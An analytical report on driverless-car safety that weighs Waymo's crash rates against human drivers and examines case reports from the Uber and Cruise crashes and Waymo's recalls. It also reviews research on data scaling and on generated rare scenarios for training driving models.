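In the United States, NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Jalopnik lists Tesla among the companies that don't share their mileage. The order doesn't apply outside the United States, where Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony AI mostly operate. To compare one of them with Waymo, analysts would need its mileage, crash counts under the same definition, and a human crash rate for the same streets.

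Waymo's results are not evidence that other driverless cars are equally safe. The companies use different software and sensors, and those with good safety records may be more willing to publish their results.

### What the mileage establishes about deaths

Waymo states that it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cover 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

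At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, its fleet could have had no more than one. The fleet had roughly three crashes with "serious injury or worse", a category that includes fatal crashes, so at most three were fatal, apart from any crashes whose police reports are still missing. Depending on how many of the three were fatal, the record may be just enough to show a lower rate or may fall short. This is a rough guide because the human rate comes from somewhat different areas and years.

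The fleet has also nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes a single unchanged version of the software, and the fleet has used many.

### Needless braking

False alarms are harder to find in these records than misses. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag appears in the crash data only if something hits it. The best available clue is therefore how often other drivers run into the back of driverless cars. Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026 show where its advantage is smallest:

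| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues divided two-vehicle crashes of this type by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error includes no difference.

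Needless braking would produce this pattern, but so would careful driving without it. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over the driver behind. The records show no sign that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars more often than human-driven ones, as they probably would if Waymo's cars braked needlessly often enough to outweigh everything else they do well.

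Waymo's comparison would miss some of the harm from sudden stops, because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops abruptly for a bag and the driver behind swerves into the next lane and hits someone else, the company may have to report the crash to the regulator, but the comparison would leave it out. Waymo has a good reason for this rule, since police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched. But the comparison misses more of the harm caused by whichever kind of driver makes more needless stops.

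Crash data leave out braking that doesn't lead to a collision. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions riders who experienced sudden stops, which shows that such stops happen but not how often. To measure false alarms, a company would have to publish how many hard stops its cars make per thousand miles and what share had no valid reason, along with the same figures for human drivers.

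### Blocked roads and ambulances

A driverless car can do serious harm without hitting anything. An opinion article on Streetsblog, a site about transport policy, points out that crash statistics leave out driverless cars that block bicycle lanes or ambulances, or illegally pass school buses. For example, a fleet's crash rate stays the same if a stranded robotaxi delays an ambulance by five minutes and the patient dies.

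On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As they left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and held up some people for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one car caught fire.

Such evenings also show a weakness of rates per mile, which count each car's failure as a separate event. Cars that run the same software are likely to respond to the same crowd in the same way, so one unusual situation can stop many of them at once. Traffic can get around a single stranded car, but twenty stranded in the same few streets can close a district.

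Human drivers also block junctions and ambulances, but police crash records don't include those incidents. Without a human rate for comparison, a list of robotaxi incidents can't show whether robotaxis obstruct traffic more often than people do. But NHTSA has warned of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

### Why a growing fleet makes odd events routine

Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars and now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Entrepreneur. At that mileage, the fleet would encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles about 21 times a year, or once every two and a half weeks. When the fleet was a fifth of the size, it would have encountered the same event about four times a year, assuming it drove a fifth of the distance. The cars are no more likely to fail on any given mile, but rare failures now happen often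 enough to be reported regularly.

A larger fleet also encounters rare events sooner. An event that occurs once in a billion miles would have taken the smaller fleet about 24 years to encounter on average, but takes the present fleet about five. Because there are many thousands of kinds of rare events, a larger fleet will keep producing failures that nobody has seen before.

Waymo's total number of injury crashes rose by half between the end of December 2025 and the end of June 2026, from about 122 to about 183. Mileage rose faster, so the rate fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

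Growth also exposes a fleet to new conditions, so some kinds of failure may be more common per mile in newer cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the unexpected situations to the company's spread to 15 cities. Crash data so far don't show a higher rate in newer cities. In Atlanta, a recent addition, Waymo's cars had 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. Nobody outside the companies can check the rate of blocked roads and confused cars, because the public record consists of news stories that don't give one. Growth also doesn't excuse failures in common situations, and the regulator has rejected the label "edge case" for emergency scenes.

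### A warning from 2023 and the record since

In 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run their services at all hours throughout San Francisco. Within days, one driverless car was stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, argued that nobody had worked out how to build a car that could cope with endless edge cases. He called it "insane" to expand everywhere without a solution and expected accidents to follow.

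Marcus was soon right about Cruise. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operation the same month. His claim that new situations would keep appearing has also held up, as the fireworks in San Francisco showed. But he expected expansion to be dangerous because edge cases were unsolved, and Waymo has expanded without a general solution to them while injuring far fewer people per mile so far than human drivers would have. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can keep failing in strange situations and still be much safer on average, because most injuries come from ordinary situations that its cars handle well.

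Marcus also pointed out that every driverless car then on public roads had a human supervisor on board or someone watching remotely who could help. Waymo's cars still contact remote staff in some difficult or uncommon situations. The company's crash rates therefore measure the combined performance of the software and remote staff, and do not measure how the software would handle those situations alone.

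## Case reports: what driverless cars missed or wrongly heeded

Investigators' reports and recall filings sometimes explain why a driverless car drove into a flood or past a school bus, because they describe what the software had detected and what the car did next. Crash rates show only how often the cars hit something. When a company recalls driverless cars, it usually updates their software without taking them off the road, often before it files anything, and gives NHTSA a written account of the defect.

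These documents exist only because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the same software handled the same situation well. The companies also write the recall filings themselves. NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on gates, school buses, floods and work zones. It disclosed only a sentence or two elsewhere on the form.

### The pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

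On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The software was driving, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in report HAR-19/03.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 300 feet away and travelling at about 45 mph. The software tracked her from then on but classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, never as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed the label, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one.

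Software needs at least two positions to tell where something is going. Suppose a woman walks across a road at 4 feet per second. Two positions a second apart are enough to predict that in five seconds she will be 20 feet further across, in the car's lane. If the software relabels her and discards the earlier position, it has to rely on what it expects of the new kind of object, for instance that cyclists keep to their lane. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, likewise attributes the failure to predict Herzberg's path to the changing labels. Fortune (2019) reported the NTSB's finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, so even the right label might not have helped.

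The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, but the car still did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because they worried that the unfinished software would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and left those cases to the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for several contributing failures.

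Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a company's claim about a single scene, but it suggests that the original sensor data were good enough. Engineers chose to discard the old positions, delay the brakes and leave out jaywalkers, so the crash is weak evidence about learning from data. The unstable labels may be an exception, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, but the labels would have done much less harm if the software had kept her path.

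### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service began with a human driver. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

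| Seconds before or after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her, in view of the Cruise car's camera. |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her, apart from intermittent detections. |
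| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would still avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.8 | The car stops, and moves off again about a twentieth of a second later. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It relied on a learned prediction that she would be out of its lane before the driverless car arrived, and the driverless car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing that lane. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software did not account for the danger that the Nissan posed to her.

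The car finally braked because of a cruder check, which registered that something occupied the road ahead and treated it as a possible person without identifying it. Later, a wheel slipped because of the woman trapped under the car, and the software cut the manoeuvre short, again without recognising a pedestrian. If the manoeuvre had continued, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic. Here the software wrongly treated the collision as one. Carrier Management (2024) summarises an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and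 neither classified nor tracked them.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes an update to the software that detects collisions and chooses a response. Cruise says the update would have kept the car where it was. The filing mentions no change that would help a car anticipate such a crash, although Exponent counted the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

Cruise also searched its old driving data and ran simulations, and estimated that the fault might cause one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles. If every such collision caused a serious injury, this fault alone would cause serious-injury crashes at between a twentieth and half of the human rate.

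### Waymo's recalls up to the summer of 2026

Waymo's early recalls followed minor crashes. The company recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two collisions in Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists recalls issued because the cars wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move, and because of how they responded to poles.

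**Gates and chains.** In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because some had driven into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, so an outsider can't tell whether the cars missed the barriers or misjudged them. A thin chain reflects little laser light, and the software may have missed it or discarded the faint readings as noise, but this explanation is less convincing for a gate. Waymo says a new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gives no figures.

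**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", including buses. This caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was obstructing the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

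The cars had therefore detected the bus and begun to yield to it. The software then gave more weight to keeping out of the bus's way than to the signals to wait. Keeping out of the way would be right for an ordinary bus trying to pull out. Waymo's fix gives priority to waiting for the school bus.

A change to one part of the software had broken the behaviour of another. This shows why Koopman and Wagner worry that developers can't repeat all their road tests for every update. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet, and had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. The company reports 12 citations and no collisions from the fault.

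**Flooded lanes.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. Waymo does not explain why the software behaved this way, but slowing down is usually the right response, because most water on a road is shallow and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

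As an interim remedy, Waymo changed maps and weather restrictions to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding is likely. This reduced the cars' operational design domain but did not change how the software responds to water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the permanent remedy as still to come. These restrictions protect people immediately, but only from foreseeable floods.

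**Freeway work zones.** Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. An empty lane is often the safest place to go when traffic is crowded or erratic, and a closed lane is usually empty, which may be why the software chose it. A passenger's account in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis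 after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* is consistent with this. He recalled that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" when his Waymo sped up among the construction signs.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars with the same software probably met the same closures and made the same mistake, so the number of independent failures is closer to three than to 13.

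Waymo's update helped its cars recognize work zones better, ranked the zones above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also let its remote staff do more if a car entered one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

### What happened after the fixes

Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, based on a new recall filing, 26E086. According to Waymo, none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

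California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department cited three entries into work zones in Burlingame, near San Francisco. Another Waymo had tried to get around a police car during a "traffic break", in which officers drive slowly back and forth across every lane with their lights flashing to hold traffic back. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving across the road with lights on plainly did not want anyone to pass. Waymo has since stopped freeway trips nationwide and is still working on a remedy.

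The June update evidently did not fully solve the problem, but the counts don't show how much it helped. Waymo's cars entered work zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of cars under recall was 16 per cent higher in November, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, but nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without the freeway mileage.

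It is also unclear whether the same fault caused both sets of incidents. The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributes the later ones to "unusual circumstances". Cones, signs, parked trucks or a moving police car can close a lane, and an update that works for one kind of closure may not work for the others. If that happened here, the sequence would match Koopman's warning about the cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

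School-bus violations continued after the fix too. The Austin school district had listed 19 violations by November 2025, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo's update. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

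The fix may still have helped, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. But the fix was either incomplete or addressed only one of several reasons why the cars passed buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation.

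Waymo's other recall of November 2026 concerns the car that stopped for a police officer in May, lost sight of him, then moved off and crashed. The company began sending out an update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November. Waymo says only that the update improves the response to manual commands. It is not known whether the software now keeps following an officer's order after losing sight of the officer.

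### Detection, priority and memory

| Case | What the software had detected | What decided the car's action | What it discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | A moving object, under changing labels | A delay against false alarms and reliance on the operator | Her earlier positions |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The woman, then an unidentified obstacle | The routine for a side collision | Signs that she was under the car |
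| Waymo, gates and chains | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The barrier |
| Waymo, school buses | The bus | Keeping out of the bus's way | The signals to wait |
| Waymo, floods | Possibly impassable water | Carrying on at reduced speed | The chance that the water was too deep |
| Waymo, work zones | Not the signs in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Avoiding other hazards, in at least some cases | Signs and cones |
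| Waymo, hidden officer | The officer's signal to stop | A junction that looked clear | The earlier signal |

The missed ramp signs in Phoenix are the only clear failure of detection among Waymo's recalls. In the school bus and flood cases, the software detected what mattered, but another consideration overrode it. Better sensors would not have corrected either problem, and more pictures of school buses would probably have helped little, because the cars were already stopping for them.

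In three of the cases, the software lost or stopped using information it once had: the path Herzberg had walked, the pedestrian the Nissan had just hit, and the officer's order. A policy that acts only on the current scene can't handle such situations, but the experiments with copied motion showed that giving it more information about the past also has risks.

The reports seldom make clear which faults came from learning. Exponent described Cruise's prediction of the woman's movements as machine-learned, but the pullover may have followed a routine written by engineers. In Waymo's account of the school-bus fault, the preference for not obstructing priority vehicles could be a hand-written rule, a penalty in the planning software or something a network learned from human drivers. If it was a rule, the failure resembles the old problem of writing a good default and foreseeing its exceptions.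 The filings are good evidence that driverless cars sometimes weigh inputs wrongly, but they don't establish that a spurious feature or causal confusion was responsible.

Recalls also probably under-represent the rarest situations, because a strange event that happens once and harms nobody is much less likely to lead to a filing. NHTSA opened the investigation that led to the recall over gates and chains after 22 incident reports, and the school-bus recall followed a series of citations. Recalls under-represent false alarms too. The Waymo recalls described here all concern cars that hit something or drove where they should have stopped or stayed out, not cars that braked needlessly.

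### The dispute over what counts as an edge case

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes his examples of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes are edge cases and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

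In safety engineering, that term covers systems whose parts all work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Koopman applies it to the Cruise crash, for which Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. In the letter, Morrison named no companies or incidents and gave no rates. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that Morrison asked for solutions by the end of July but specified no penalties.

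Companies have tended to stress how unusual their failures were. Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" in its filing, and Koopman notes that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". By contrast, in its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA described the obstacles in several collisions, including gates and chains, as "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid.

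Part of the disagreement comes from how narrowly people describe an event. One car very rarely throws a pedestrian under another. Oncoming traffic much more often leaves a pedestrian stranded on a crosswalk, and a car that slowed for that would have been better placed when the rare event followed. The Tempe crash sounds unusual when described as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road outside a crosswalk, but the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists a day near the site.

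A familiar problem can also cause failures when it occurs in many places at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo, they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this, and the blackout produced a surge of requests that delayed the answers. Testing one dead light at a time would not have revealed the problem. Smoke is another item on Morrison's list that has led to a recall, by Zoox.

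Few of Waymo's recalls involve an edge case in the strict sense. The company had software for yielding to school buses and for detecting floodwater, and every learner driver in America has to know about school buses, work zones and police signals. The traffic break is a better example, because even an experienced driver may never have seen one.

The label also affects the choice of remedy. If a model fails because its data contain too few examples of a situation, collecting or generating more may help. In the school-bus recall, the cars had already recognised the bus, so they needed something more specific, either a corrected order of priorities or examples in which keeping out of a bus's way conflicts with waiting for it.

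## Trials of training on rare and generated cases

The simplest way to get more examples of rare situations is to record more driving, and two companies have measured how much this improves their models.

### What more driving data achieves

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained an end-to-end model at the chipmaker NVIDIA, repeatedly doubling the amount of driving data from 16 hours to 8,192. The model predicted the car's path over the next three seconds, mainly from a camera image. Its error was the distance between the predicted end point and where the car actually ended up.

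The error behaved like the sum of a fixed floor and a remainder that shrank as the number of hours to the power −0.396, so ten times as much data divided the remainder by about 2.5. This is faster than the text models of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose exponent was 0.28, and much faster than the 0.1 in Mobileye's theoretical argument. But it is weak evidence about rare events, because lane keeping made up 91.8 per cent of the data and dominates the average. The results by manoeuvre are more informative:

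| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error after 4,096 hours | Error after 8,192 hours | Improvement | Hours a larger model needed to match the 8,192-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 2.5% | 2,970 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 3.5% | 2,597 |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 2.5% | 1,815 |

The less common manoeuvres had almost twice the error of lane keeping, but they improved at least as fast in the last doubling. The fitted curves imply that, over the whole range, the error fell by about 40 per cent for lane keeping and turning but only 30 per cent for lane changes. These manoeuvres are less common than driving straight on, but a driver still changes lanes many times a day. Events such as someone falling off a scooter are much rarer, and a driver may never see one.

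After 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93 per cent of the error, so by this formula no amount of similar data could improve the model by more than about 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take 4,000 more hours, a 3 per cent improvement 29,000 and a 5 per cent improvement 273,000. These estimates are probably optimistic, since an earlier fit had predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for the accuracy that took 8,192. But part of the floor came from the model's small size. The larger model in the table matched the smaller one's overall accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

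In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models received the objects, road lines and traffic lights detected by a perception system, rather than images. The best model size and the best number of training examples both grew as powers of computing power, with exponents of 0.63 and 0.44 respectively. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents don't measure how fast errors fall as computing power grows.

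For the same computing power, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of that computing power for training on examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need the extra data to learn less common kinds of driving. They also cite earlier work that found similar differences for other kinds of data, so uncommon driving may not explain the difference.

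The two companies' results conflict once the models have to drive. Comparing a predicted path with a recording is an *open-loop* test, because the prediction never changes what the model receives next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what it receives next. Waymo's models failed less often in closed-loop tests as training grew, on scenes that the researchers had picked for being interesting and varied. A failure meant causing a collision or covering a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. NVIDIA's model stopped improving after 256 hours of data, when it could drive about a kilometre on a simulated highway before leaving the road. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise found that closed-loop driving did not keep improving with more data.

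The tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. NVIDIA's model had to interpret a simulator's artificial images, while Waymo's models received objects that had already been identified. Waymo also enlarged its models as it added data. Neither company's curves separate rare situations from common ones. Some evidence suggests that the choice of data matters as much as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones.

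### Finding rare clips and scoring what a model does with them

Waymo has published about 4,000 short recordings of unusual situations, such as construction zones during a marathon. *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) quotes the company's estimate that such events occur with a frequency of less than 0.003 per cent in daily driving. If that is a share of driving time, it is less than about one second in every nine hours.

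A rare situation often has more than one acceptable response, so scoring a model by its distance from the recorded path can penalise a sensible plan. For Waymo's data set, people therefore rated three possible paths for each scene. A model's path gets the rating of a rated path it stays close to, and its score drops quickly as it moves further away.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked this score on 151 of the scenes by asking people whether a model's path added any threat that the expert driver's path did not. Labellers judged that Poutine, a leading model, added a threat in 65 per cent of scenes, and that RAP, another, did so in 51 per cent. Even among the paths with the highest Waymo scores, 40 per cent added a threat. These are not crash rates, because Sun and colleagues, who are proposing a rival test, counted 32 kinds of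 threat, including merely poor driving, and told the labellers to flag anything plausible. Threats of a collision appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths and 9 per cent of RAP's.

A model trained on rare clips may still ignore what makes them rare. When Keskar and colleagues gave their model blank images, its average error hardly changed. The model was apparently extrapolating the car's past motion, much like the copying policies in the simulator experiments.

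*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional that has a stricter rule for what to include. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated front-camera clips from 1 (routine) to 10 (very challenging or rare). A clip qualified only if an unusual object or event changed what the car did, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lanes. Human experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them. The data set contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

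This rule separates oddities that matter from those that don't, a distinction ordinary recordings leave unmarked. But it relies on the car having reacted. If the car wrongly ignored a hazard, the clip would look like one in which the hazard was irrelevant. The experts could also find only the false alarms in Gemini's ratings, because nobody reviewed the clips it rated below 5. A model trained on these clips alone might learn that every odd thing calls for a reaction. To learn that a stop sign on a T-shirt calls for none, it would also need some of the rejected clips.

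### Generating the missing cases

Some situations are so rare that searching recorded driving finds almost no examples. One example in *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, further trained a video generator on an equal mix of those clips and ordinary driving, so that it would keep its general abilities. It then produced 500 ten-second clips of tree-carrying trucks in varied surroundings.

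A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found one of the 99 labelled tree trucks in a test (1.0 per cent). Adding the 500 generated clips to its training data raised this to 69 (69.7 per cent). Its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed almost the same (66.7 and 66.8 per cent), so the gain did not come from labelling everything a truck.

The improvement is very large, but it is for one kind of object. With so few real clips, the 99 examples probably show only a handful of trucks, and if the generator learned from the same trucks, detecting them was easier than detecting a new one would be. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a detector on the few real clips repeated many times, which might have achieved part of the gain without a generator. They report no results for other disguised vehicles, such as a van covered in balloons.

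Somebody had to know that tree trucks were a problem before generating them. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, automated the step of identifying the problem for dangerous encounters with other vehicles. They first examined simulated collisions by two end-to-end models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its crashes. Unlike the tree truck, which was a failure of detection, these crashes mostly came from bad planning.

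To find scenes that a planner handles badly, the researchers had to calculate how small changes in another car's movements would alter the planner's response, which would have taken far too long with rendered video. So they kept the model's planning part and replaced its image-processing part with a small network that receives exact positions. They then adjusted the other car's steering and acceleration step by step until it threatened a collision. In a separate calculation, they looked for an escape path in each scene. This path served as the right answer in training, and they discarded scenes without one. They rendered only the final 50 scenes for each planner as video.

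The researchers then retrained each planner on its 50 scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, and tested it in a different simulator with stationary, oncoming and side-approaching vehicles. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision, in per cent:

| Scenes added in training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recoveries from the car's own deviations | 23.8 | 34.7 |
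| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Threats aimed at no particular planner | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Threats aimed at the other planner | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Threats aimed at this planner | 12.2 | 19.2 |

Scenes aimed at a planner's own weaknesses helped it most. SparseDrive still got more than three-quarters of the benefit when trained on scenes designed for DiffusionDrive, but DiffusionDrive got only about a third when trained on scenes designed for SparseDrive. A developer may therefore have to repeat the search for useful scenes for each new model.

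The gains partly carried over to kinds of cases that the search had rarely produced. DiffusionDrive's scenes mostly showed cars cutting in and included almost no head-on threats, yet its score for oncoming vehicles rose from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5. Its score for vehicles from the side rose much more, from 2.85 to 4.35. Ordinary driving changed little, which suggests the planners had not simply learned to brake at everything. The scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists and only one threatening vehicle each, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains would extend to a fallen motorcyclist or a police officer.

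### Targeted training and the case for scale

Mobileye argues against relying on data collection alone and promotes Meteor, its tool for targeted training. The trials with generated scenes support targeted training in general, since 50 well-chosen scenes roughly halved the collision rates of two planners. But they did not test Meteor, and its effectiveness remains Mobileye's own claim.

Targeted training can also address only failures that someone has noticed or that a search can generate, and more computing power doesn't remove this limit. The search by Seyam and colleagues took only about 100 hours of processor time per planner, including the video, and nobody specified which types of threat to look for. But it could vary only one vehicle's movements, so it could never have produced a person holding a stop sign.

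Developers of end-to-end models expect to improve them largely by adding data and computing power. Naumann and colleagues present this as the attraction of the approach, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such training needs. The team's results only partly support this expectation. The larger model learned much faster from the same data, but adding more data helped only a little, and the team recommended targeted data collection. Waymo's results support scaling more strongly, but they come from internal data that outsiders cannot check and from models that depend on a separate perception system.

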